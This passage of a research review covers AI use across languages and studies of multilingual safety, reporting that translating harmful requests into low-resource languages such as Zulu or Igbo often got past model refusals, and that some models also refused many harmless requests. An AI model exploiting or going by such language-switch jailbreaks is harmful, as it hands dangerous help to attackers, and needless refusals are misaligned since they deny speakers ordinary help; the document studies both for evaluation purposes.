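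Burmese is in the low tier, so at least a million people were using ChatGPT mainly in a low-resource language. This shows that speakers of such languages are not entirely shut out. It is weaker evidence that they have caught up, because a language that starts with very few users can grow quickly in percentage terms.

OpenAI's count covers adults on individual plans but not business or education accounts, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) notes. The article also cites earlier evidence that ChatGPT's search feature often searches in English even when the user has written in another language. A user who asks a question in Burmese may therefore get a Burmese answer that is based on English web pages and may not fit conditions in Myanmar.

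Most other figures count people by country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product:

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% |
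| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Laos | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Ethiopia | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% |

These estimates are rough, especially in Africa. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), the company starts from usage data it collects, then adjusts for how many people own desktop computers and how many use phones. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate must depend heavily on this adjustment. Nigeria has the same figure as Ghana, Niger, Mali and eight other West African countries in all three periods Microsoft reports. These figures are apparently regional estimates, so they cannot show whether Nigerians use AI more than their neighbours do.

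Microsoft attributes part of Asia's rapid growth in AI use to models' better performance in local languages. The evidence is good in Japan and South Korea, where use rose as models improved in Japanese and Korean, but weaker elsewhere. Thailand, Laos and Cambodia are on Microsoft's list of the fastest-growing countries, but the 14-language benchmark it cites does not include Thai, Lao or Khmer. The benchmark does include Swahili, yet use in Kenya grew more slowly than it did worldwide.

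Whether poorer countries are catching up depends on the measure. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, countries in Africa, Latin America and Oceania are narrowing the gap with early adopters. Microsoft finds that the gap between the global North and South is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. By the second quarter, 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South used AI, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Throughout this period, people in the North remained 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely as people in the South to use AI, according to Microsoft's data. OpenAI counts only ChatGPT users, while Microsoft tries to count users of any generative AI product.

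India shows how quickly the number of users can rise when access is cheap. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026) reported in February that students were driving growth there. By November India had moved into first place, and an OpenAI executive said its weekly users had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The executive gave no new total.

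Indians can use ChatGPT for free or pay 399 rupees a month for the Go plan. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that OpenAI is introducing advertisements on both. OpenAI is also providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences through Indian universities and colleges, according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Meta has put its own assistant inside WhatsApp, so people don't need to install another app, but OpenAI's figures do not cover those users.

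None of the Indian figures is broken down by language, although people in India speak about 456. A student in Lucknow might speak Hindi at home but write to ChatGPT in English, with some Hindi words in Latin letters. India's total includes her, but she shouldn't be counted as a user of ChatGPT in Hindi. OpenAI's classification by language probably undercounts people who use a low-resource language some of the time, because someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Yoruba counts as an English user.

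### How much does language hold adoption back?

Misra and colleagues estimate that language lowers AI use by about 20%. They based this on Microsoft's figures for 147 countries, labelling each country by how much digital text exists in its dominant language. In 2025, the average share of people using AI was 9.9% in countries whose dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% in the others.

Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for income, electricity, internet access and age. They estimated that 12.1% of people in the low-resource group would have used AI without the language barrier, compared with the 10.0% who did. The remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points is less than a fifth of the original one. The 20% figure is this gap divided by actual use, and dividing it by expected use gives about 17%.

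The 20% estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%. The researchers could not rule out an effect of zero with two of the four statistical methods they tried. They found no clear sign that the gap had grown or shrunk since 2024.

More fundamentally, countries are poor proxies for languages. The study labels Nigeria and Kenya high-resource, presumably because English is an official language in both, so tens of millions of Hausa and Yoruba speakers are counted in the high-resource group. Indonesia is in the low-resource group, even though the researchers list Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Such mislabelling would usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true effect of language could be larger. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, and acknowledge that good data on second languages often do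 not exist.

### Who is still excluded?

For many people, the main obstacle to using conversational AI is access rather than language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI (electricity, an internet connection and a computing device). In the global South, 65.7% of people have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity, connectivity and skills among the main constraints. An Ethiopian farmer who is offline could not use a chatbot even if its Amharic were perfect, and the older idea of digital exclusion describes the farmer's position well.

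Speakers of unwritten languages cannot type to a chatbot in their own language. Speech technology could help them, but developers need recordings to build it, and most of these languages have few. Other people speak a written language but never learned to read it.

The broadest survey of the world's 7,000 or so languages is *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), by Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues. They counted the models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, for each of 6,003 languages with at least one recorded word, for every December from 2020 to 2025.

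The number of models falls steeply as one moves down the ranking. The researchers describe it with a power law:

number of models for the language at rank *k* = *C* / *k*^α

*C* is a constant, and a larger α means the number of models falls faster with rank. For roughly the first 116 languages, α is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank of another has about 54% as many models. For lower-ranked languages, α is 1.69 and a language at twice the rank has only about 31% as many. Nearly all the languages in the first group are official languages of a state or an international body and are supported by schools and publishers.

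The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million speakers. Some wealthy countries also neglect their smaller languages, and many of the languages with no models belong to communities in California and Queensland.

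Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. This is compatible with the narrowing gaps in Anthropic's scores, because the study counts models on Hugging Face rather than testing how well they work. The count leaves out Claude and ChatGPT, and one large commercial model can serve dozens of languages. The researchers observe that another 50,000 English models add little to what English speakers can already do, and acknowledge that a listing shows that somebody worked on a language, not that the model is any good. Test scores are better evidence of what a chatbot user gets, but they exist for only a few languages, and for thousands of others a count of models is the only evidence.

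The researchers also built an index, EQUATE, to identify languages for which developers could feasibly build AI tools. It combines 29 features into three scores: AI resources such as datasets, digital infrastructure, and social and economic conditions. Surveys of experts determined each feature's weight. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), reduced if the language lacks certain yes-or-no features, such as a translation of the Bible.

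When scores are uneven, their geometric mean is lower than their ordinary average. A language that scores 0.8 for infrastructure, 0.8 for social conditions and 0.1 for AI resources gets 0.4 (the cube root of 0.064) instead of 0.57. Good internet access therefore cannot fully make up for an almost complete lack of text.

By this measure, 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, have the foundations for AI tools but fewer than three models or other language technologies. Developers' choices do more than any technical barrier to exclude speakers of these languages. EQUATE does not measure whether existing chatbots are safe or useful in a language. A high score also does not show whether a community wants AI in its language, which Occhini and colleagues think developers can learn only by working with its speakers.

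## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages?

Some models refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages, but others no longer do in the languages researchers have tested most. In 2023 GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English, and small open-weight models from 2024 still show large gaps. By late 2025 most leading models gave harmful answers about as often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource languages. There is much less evidence about languages with fewer resources, such as Khmer or Igala, and most of it suggests that models refuse less often in them.

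### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known figure in this field, 79%, comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and sorted the replies by hand as harmful, refusals or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests in English, but to 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. GPT-4 did not refuse more often in Hmong and Guarani, despite the lower figures. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, and two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear, often because it just identified the language or translated the request into English.

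The 79% is higher than the rate for any single language because it counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four. That is a sensible way to measure the danger from an attacker who can try every language, but for a Zulu speaker who writes only in Zulu, the relevant figure is 53%. The average over the four languages is 35%.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the researchers also considered ordinary users who might come across harmful answers without trying to. They built a test called MultiJail from 315 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into nine languages, three from each resource tier. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These are the unsafe rates:

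| Model | English | High tier (without English) | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues summarised this as about three times as much harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Compared with English alone, the ratio was much larger, at about 24 to 1 for ChatGPT and 11 to 1 for GPT-4. But even in low-resource languages, roughly 85% to 90% of the replies were not harmful.

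The results depend just as much on which requests are tested. In a preliminary trial with only 15 requests, all written to get past safeguards, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource languages.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested GPT-4 on machine-translated requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. Its harmful rate, which excludes irrelevant replies, was between 0% and 2% in every high-resource language and between 25% (Halh Mongolian) and 38% (Igbo) in the low-resource ones. This differs from the unsafe rate that other studies use. In Hausa, for example, 24% of GPT-4's replies were irrelevant and 32% of the rest were harmful, so about 24% of all replies were harmful. Counting every reply lowers the average harmful rate for the nine low-resource languages from 30%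 to about 22%.

In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an early small model, had a harmful rate of 36% in high-resource languages and 57% in low-resource ones.

### Old figures in new papers

Papers published in 2026 still repeat these numbers, often without the details needed to interpret them. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites the 79% figure without explaining that it combines four languages. A review of 50 studies by Lemofouet and colleagues presents the figure as early evidence and contrasts it with a rate below 15% for high-resource languages, but that limit applies to each language separately. Calculated in the same way as the 79%, the combined rate was 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four mid-resource ones, so the contrast remains large.

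A more serious example is *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract states that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. These figures come from Shen and colleagues, who give them for GPT-4 in their introduction. However, their 1% is for high-resource languages as a group, and their table of GPT-4 results does not include English. The 35% does not match that table either, since the low-resource average there is 30% and only Igbo exceeds 35%.

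A reader of the abstract alone would also think the figures describe language models in general in 2026. The body of the paper names GPT-4, but its opening lines describe what GPT-5 writes in Javanese and cite the same study. That study appeared in January 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5. Shen and colleagues may well have been right about GPT-4, but their results cannot establish how a later model behaves.

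### Small open-weight models

The clearest recent evidence of a gap comes from a June 2026 study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues. They tested three open-weight models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and small enough to run on a single graphics card. In each language, they gave each model 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, all machine-translated from English datasets.

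Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 87.9% in the high tier, 78.9% in the medium tier and 43.9% in the low tier. The averages conceal large differences between models. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the refusal rate on harmful requests and the second is the rate on harmless ones:

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
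| High-tier average | 85.6% / 0.9% | 94.5% / 1.7% | 83.5% / 0.6% |
| Medium-tier average | 74.4% / 2.5% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% |
| Low-tier average | 28.8% / 13.5% | 70.3% / 10.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
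| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

Gemma refused more than twice as many harmful requests in the low tier as either of the other models, although it is only slightly larger. Model size therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and Google's training choices probably contributed. Gemma's refusal rate still fell by 24 percentage points between the high and low tiers.

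Qwen's safety training had almost no effect in Amharic. It declined 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its selectivity was slightly negative. In Yoruba it declined 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any low-resource language, but it also declined 39.8% of harmless ones. Those refusals would give Yoruba speakers little protection while denying them many ordinary answers. A study that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have ranked Yoruba as Qwen's safest low-resource language.

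A language's tier also only partly predicts how a model will behave in it. Llama declined only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-tier language, and 50.5% in Korean, compared with 75% or more in Greek and Hebrew. Qwen did worse in Swahili than in Sinhala or Yoruba.

These rates may make the models look slightly safer than they are, because the model that labelled the replies tended to overcount refusals. The three models are old by the standards of late 2026, but people can still download them and build products on them. Safety training may be the only protection that users of those products have.

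### Leading models on MultiJail

The strongest evidence that the gap has closed comes from an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean by the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. The researchers reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 replies, which works out to two from each model for every request in each of ten languages. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource tier and 22.2% in the high-resource tier, which here included English.

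The gap differed greatly between models:

| Model | Class | Low-tier minus high-tier unsafe rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | −0.2 |
| o4-mini | Closed | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Large, open-weight | −0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Large, open-weight | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Large, open-weight | −1.5 |
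| Llama 4 | Large, open-weight | −1.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Large, open-weight | +8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Small, open-weight | +0.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | Small, open-weight | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Small, open-weight | +17.4 |

Nine of the 13 models have gaps within 1.5 points of zero, and seven were slightly safer in the low tier. The other four account for the entire average gap. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within one point, but they list Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8, which is still small compared with Llama 3.1-8B's gap.

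The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the significance tests. The researchers report p = 0.24 for the overall difference, which means that if there were no real gap, a difference at least this large would appear about 24% of the time. But a test that treated each of the roughly 24,600 low-tier and 32,800 high-tier replies as a separate observation would give a p-value far below 0.001 for a difference of 2.3 points. A p-value of 0.24 is about what 1,900 observations would give, so the researchers may have averaged the replies before testing them. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1-8B's +17.4, which is hard to understand if both models answered the same requests.

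An average unsafe rate above 20% in both tiers would mean that English speakers were poorly protected too. It would not show that models have become less safe since 2023, when GPT-4's rate in the high tier was 3.6%, because the two studies averaged over different models and scored replies differently.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail on a much larger scale, testing GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in 61 configurations, most of which differed only in how random the output was. The study collected ten replies to each request, 1.9 million in all. Overall unsafe rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one Grok configuration.

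English had the highest unsafe rate in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model might look safe in Bengali just because it cannot understand the request, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found such failures in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. When they repeated the test with a different set of requests, English had the highest unsafe rate in 22 of 53 configurations.

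Grok's result reflects weak protection in English more than strong protection in Bengali, because its unsafe-response rate in Bengali was well above the overall rates for Claude models (2.3% to 4.4%) and GPT models (4.2% to 6.6%). GPT models often still fit the older pattern, with their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The researchers collected ten replies to each request, so they could also measure consistency. Models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another. Even when two languages have the same average unsafe rate, a user who repeats a request can be more likely to get a harmful answer in one of them. Most studies collect only one or two replies per request and would miss this difference.

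The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* suggests that closed and open-weight models also differ in Korean, a medium-tier language. It included short, direct versions of 1,235 harmful requests. On requests not tied to a particular country, the closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English on average, while the five large open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often. So an open-weight model such as Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 can show no gap between the tiers on MultiJail and still belong to a group that complies more often in Korean than in English on other harmful requests.

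When given longer prompts that experts had written to defeat safeguards, most models of both kinds gave less harmful replies in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because the experts had refined their prompts in English, against models trained mainly for English speakers, and the prompts lost some of their effect in translation. Some of the extra safety also came from greater caution, which left ordinary users with less help. Some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

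### Gemini in four West African languages

The only African language in MultiJail is Swahili. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four other African languages in January 2026. Gemini refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers. If these rates are roughly accurate, a leading commercial model had as large a gap as small open-weight models.

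But the test used only 14 prompts per language. Igala's 35% represents five refusals, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 61%. For English, with 13 refusals, the range is roughly 69% to 99%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between English and Igala. Chance could easily explain the differences among the West African languages, since Yoruba's range of about 33% to 79% overlaps Igala's. Faruna argues that refusals become less frequent as the amount of text in a language decreases, but 14 prompts per language are too few to establish that order.

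The English prompts were also short and blunt, while the others placed a harmful request in a setting that would be familiar to local speakers. Faruna maintains that language had more effect than wording and that Gemini also refused most English prompts with a cultural setting, but gives no refusal rate for those prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the change of language. The software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it may have counted a refusal written in Hausa as an answer. The study is a good reason to run a larger test, but it provides a poor estimate of how often Gemini refuses harmful requests in Igala.

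### Why the results differ

The age and size of the models explain part of the disagreement. On MultiJail, GPT-4's unsafe rate in 2023 was 6.6 points higher in the low tier than in the high tier, while GPT-5.2's was 0.2 points lower. The comparison is rough because the later high tier included English, but the direction is clear. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a large gap both in the replication and in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. Mistral Large 3, which is newer and much larger, still had a gap of 8.8 points.

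Age and size are not the whole explanation. Gemma-2-9B had a gap of only 0.7 points in the replication, but its refusal rate fell by 24 points in the 23-language study. The results differ partly because MultiJail counts harmful answers, whereas the 23-language study counted refusals, and some replies are neither.

The two studies also differ in the languages they cover. Swahili is the only low-resource language in both, and Gemma's refusal rate in Swahili was 86.2%, just 8 points below its average for high-tier languages. Its rate in Burmese, which MultiJail does not cover, was 54.9%.

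The 2023 results are even better evidence that the choice of languages matters. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested the same version of GPT-4 as Deng and colleagues, and the two teams got almost the same unsafe rate in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) with different requests. The first team also tested Zulu, where the rate was 53%. A team that tested GPT-4 on MultiJail alone, which does not include Zulu, would have found only a moderate problem. The replication has the same limitation, since it has no results for Zulu, Amharic or Khmer. It does show that most leading models now treat Bengali, Swahili and Javanese much like high-resource languages.

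MultiJail has also been public since 2023. Developers could have trained their models on its requests or similar ones, so the gap may have closed more on this test than in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with other requests, which is somewhat reassuring, but those requests are public too.

Most of the evidence that the gap has closed comes from translated requests, and models may behave differently with localised prompts. Aziz and colleagues also tested their three models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited for Indonesia, in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Qwen refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. These rates are far below the same models' low-tier averages on translated requests, even though Indonesian has much more text than Khmer or Yoruba. Some of the difference must come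 from the subject matter, because IndoSafety covers harms such as misinformation, where a good reply may correct the user instead of refusing.

Localising a prompt can make a model's reply less harmful. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones but kept the prompts in English. All 14 models in their main experiment gave less harmful replies. They note that two other Korean benchmarks found the opposite. One likely reason is that *ROK-FORTRESS* kept the original harmful aim, while at least one of the other benchmarks introduced new harms specific to Korea. A model may recognise a familiar crime in a Korean setting more easily than a form of abuse that its safety training never covered.

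The newest models in these studies date from about late 2025. Anthropic's exam scores suggest that leading models understood Yoruba considerably better by November 2026, but this did not necessarily make them safer. A model with better Yoruba can recognise more harmful requests, but it can also write more usable answers to those it fails to refuse. In 2023, GPT-4's unsafe rate was lower in Hmong than in Zulu largely because so many of its Hmong replies made no sense.

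## What can go wrong when safety is measured in a low-resource language?

Measurement errors can make a published safety gap between two languages larger or smaller than the real one. A model may give a harmless answer only because it did not understand the request. The model used to judge the answers may score them wrongly, and the translator may have changed the meaning of the request. Even without such mistakes, an average can hide the requests on which speakers of a language have the least protection.

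### Harmless answers that are not refusals

The unsafe rate counts harmful answers and treats all others alike. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages and let them open an English web page that helped with the harmful task. One model judged whether the answers written after opening the page were harmful, and another sorted the answers judged harmless. A genuine refusal rejects the task or offers a safe alternative. A language deflection declines because of the language, for example by asking for a translation. A failed answer is too generic to use, misunderstands the request or makes no sense.

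The table shows what share of non-harmful answers were refusals and what share were failures, for four small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and four commercial ones. The second judge considered the remaining answers at least partly harmful.

| Language of the request | Small models: refused | Small models: failed | Commercial models: refused | Commercial models: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
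| English | 70.1% | 23.8% | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Chinese | 60.8% | 37.5% | 81.6% | 12.9% |
| Hindi | 47.9% | 49.6% | 92.2% | 4.5% |
| Swahili | 43.6% | 54.2% | 82.4% | 12.0% |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1% | 54.2% | 85.5% | 10.0% |
| Igbo | 27.3% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Lao | 23.3% | 71.2% | 88.2% | 8.2% |

In the small models, most of the harmless answers in Igbo and Lao were failures. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% of all answers in English to an average of 52.7% in Swahili, Haitian Creole, Igbo and Lao, which would look reassuring if only the unsafe rate were reported. But failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0% while refusals stayed at about 25%, so the models were less useful to someone with a harmful aim but no more likely to refuse.

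Another part of the audit counts deflections separately, which these figures do not. In that part, the request was in English, the web page was in another language, and the model had to answer in the language of the page. When that language was Igbo, 8.9% of the small models' harmless answers were refusals, 19.3% deflections and 69.6% failures. Of the commercial models' harmless Igbo answers, 81.3% were refusals.

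A model assigned all these labels, and nobody checked them by hand. The "failed" group also includes generic answers, some of which may be deliberately cautious. Generic answers made up 7.2% to 29.1% of the small models' harmless answers in the six languages other than English. Even if every generic answer were a refusal, the refusal shares in Igbo and Lao would still be well below the 70.1% in English.

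An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model receives the same 100 harmful requests in two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Genuine refusals | 72 | 24 |
| Deflections and failed answers | 8 | 56 |

The model answered 20 of 100 prompts harmfully in both language A and language B, so the unsafe rate is 20% in each. In language A, it either refused or answered harmfully 92 times, and 22% of those responses were harmful. In language B, it did so only 44 times, and 45% of those responses were harmful. If the developer improves the model's grasp of language B and nothing else changes, the unsafe rate there could rise from 20% to about 45%.

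Garbled or irrelevant replies make a language look safer when measured by its unsafe rate, but less safe when measured by its refusal rate. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count such replies as non-refusals, so Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic does not mean that it gave harmful help 95.6% of the time.

Failures are a smaller problem in languages that models handle well. After correcting for the few such failures in the Grok models, Zhang and colleagues still found English 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages, but they covered only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In Igbo, failures made up more than a quarter of the harmless answers, even for commercial models.

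### Judges that read some languages better than others

Researchers usually check a model judge against people on a sample of replies. Raw agreement can flatter the judge. If 95% of replies are safe, a judge that calls every reply safe will agree with people 95% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

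In the 23-language study, people and the judge labelled the same 600 replies, 100 from each of the six low-resource languages, and agreed on 555 (92.5%). People counted 127 refusals and the judge counted 146. Random labelling in those proportions would have produced 64.8% agreement, mainly because most replies were not refusals. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.925 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 0.787.

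The figure was 0.925 in Swahili, 0.857 in Khmer, 0.827 in Amharic, 0.750 in Yoruba, 0.712 in Sinhala and 0.630 in Burmese. The judge was less reliable in Burmese than in Swahili, but the audit did not include English for comparison.

*ROK-FORTRESS* does allow a comparison with English. Lee and colleagues had people and 14 model judges answer yes-or-no questions about whether replies contained particular harmful details. These are the kappas for five of the judges:

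| Judge | Original English | Translated Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.804 | 0.648 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.716 | 0.659 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.711 | 0.681 |
| Llama 4 | 0.671 | 0.561 |
| Kanana 2 | 0.668 | 0.671 |

Thirteen of the 14 judges did worse in Korean. The exception was Kanana 2, a Korean model, whose scores were almost the same. Two people labelling the same replies reached a kappa of 0.874 across all versions of the prompts, so the judges had room to improve. Each figure in the table comes from only about 97 tasks, so small differences between judges mean little. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to judge about 18% of the cases, so its score might have been different if it had judged them all.

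The panel of three judges that best matched people's judgments on the English prompts scored 0.882 on F1, the measure of classifier accuracy used earlier for guard models, but 0.754 on Korean prompts set in Korea. A judge that performs well in English may therefore be a poor choice elsewhere. Judges may lose more accuracy in low-resource languages such as Burmese and Yoruba, which have far less digital text than Korean, but this is a guess because the two studies asked their judges to do different things.

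Judge errors alone can create a measured safety gap between languages, especially when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 2% in both English and Khmer, and the judge catches every harmful answer. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Khmer, the measured rates will be about 3% and 7%. If the model really is less safe in Khmer and the judge instead misses harmful Khmer answers, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one.

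A conclusion about safety can depend heavily on which judge scores the replies. Llama 3.1-8B declined 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 50.5% in Korean according to the original judge, a gap of 42 points. When Aziz and colleagues scored the same replies with two guard models, the gap was about 36 points with Qwen3Guard and less than 2 with PolyGuard. The human audit did not cover Korean, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate, and Llama's apparent weakness in Korean is much less certain than the original figures suggest.

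The low-resource results also depend on which judge is used. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the Qwen model's refusal rate for harmless requests in Burmese is 26.8%, compared with 8.4% in the original count, and the model's selectivity falls from 21.1 points to 5.0. PolyGuard could not be used as another check because it does not support any of the six low-resource languages.

Human checks can also miss errors. The people who audited the 600 replies saw an English machine translation beside each one, and a translation can hide the judge's mistakes. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. Kappa averaged 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers assessed the replies, and 0.91 in the six other non-English languages, where evaluators relied on Google Translate. With only 30 replies per language, the difference may be due to chance, but people who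 read a smoothed-out translation may also find less to disagree with.

Results from imperfect judges can still be useful. Lee and colleagues found that replies were less harmful in Korean, then checked this finding using only human labels. All five models in that check still gave less harmful replies in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

### Requests that change in translation

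Most multilingual safety tests begin as English requests. A translator who misses the harmful meaning can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one. In MultiJail, one translation of "hot-wire a car" came out as "warm a car". If a model responds by explaining how to warm up a car, the test records a safe reply to a request about car theft, which the model never received.

Translation errors that remove the harmful meaning from test requests lower the measured unsafe rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of properly translated harmful requests, and 20 of the 100 requests in a test have lost their harmful meaning. The model will give about 24 harmful answers to the other 80 requests and none to those 20, so its measured unsafe rate will be about 24%, although it handles real harmful requests no more safely.

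Native speakers translated MultiJail, which should have prevented most of these errors. But when Zhang and colleagues asked other native speakers to rate the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, the raters called 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total.

On average, however, models looked slightly less safe when the translation was worse. The correlation between translation quality and safety was about 0.05 to 0.2, depending on how the researchers measured quality. One possible reason is that a mistranslation can make a request sound milder without making it harmless. Another MultiJail translator turned "roofie a drink", meaning to drug it secretly, into "steal a drink". A model may be more willing to help with a petty theft, and a judge could still mark the answer as unsafe. Translation errors can therefore make a model look safer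 or less safe, and in this dataset they seem to matter mostly for a few requests.

Researchers who use machine translation often check it by translating the requests back into English and measuring how similar they are to the originals. In the 23-language study, which used Google Translate, harmful requests scored from 88 out of 100 in Khmer to 96 in several European languages. These scores suggest that the translations kept the general meaning, but a translation can lose the one word that makes a request harmful and still closely resemble the original. Aziz and colleagues also caution that the score does not measure whether a translation sounds natural or whether people in another culture would see the same harm in it.

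An accurate translation can still be a poor test of safety. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 accurately translated requests for which models' behavior differed an unusual amount from their behavior in English. The speakers identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some requests mentioned American institutions or racial slurs that mean little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening or more formal than in English.

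English tests also leave out harms that their writers never thought of. IndoSafety, the Indonesian test on which the three small models refused so few requests, covers regional separatism, religious and ethnic tensions, supernatural claims and distortions of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. Even a careful translation of an American list would not include these. A model could therefore have the same unsafe rate in English and Javanese on MultiJail and still handle such requests badly.

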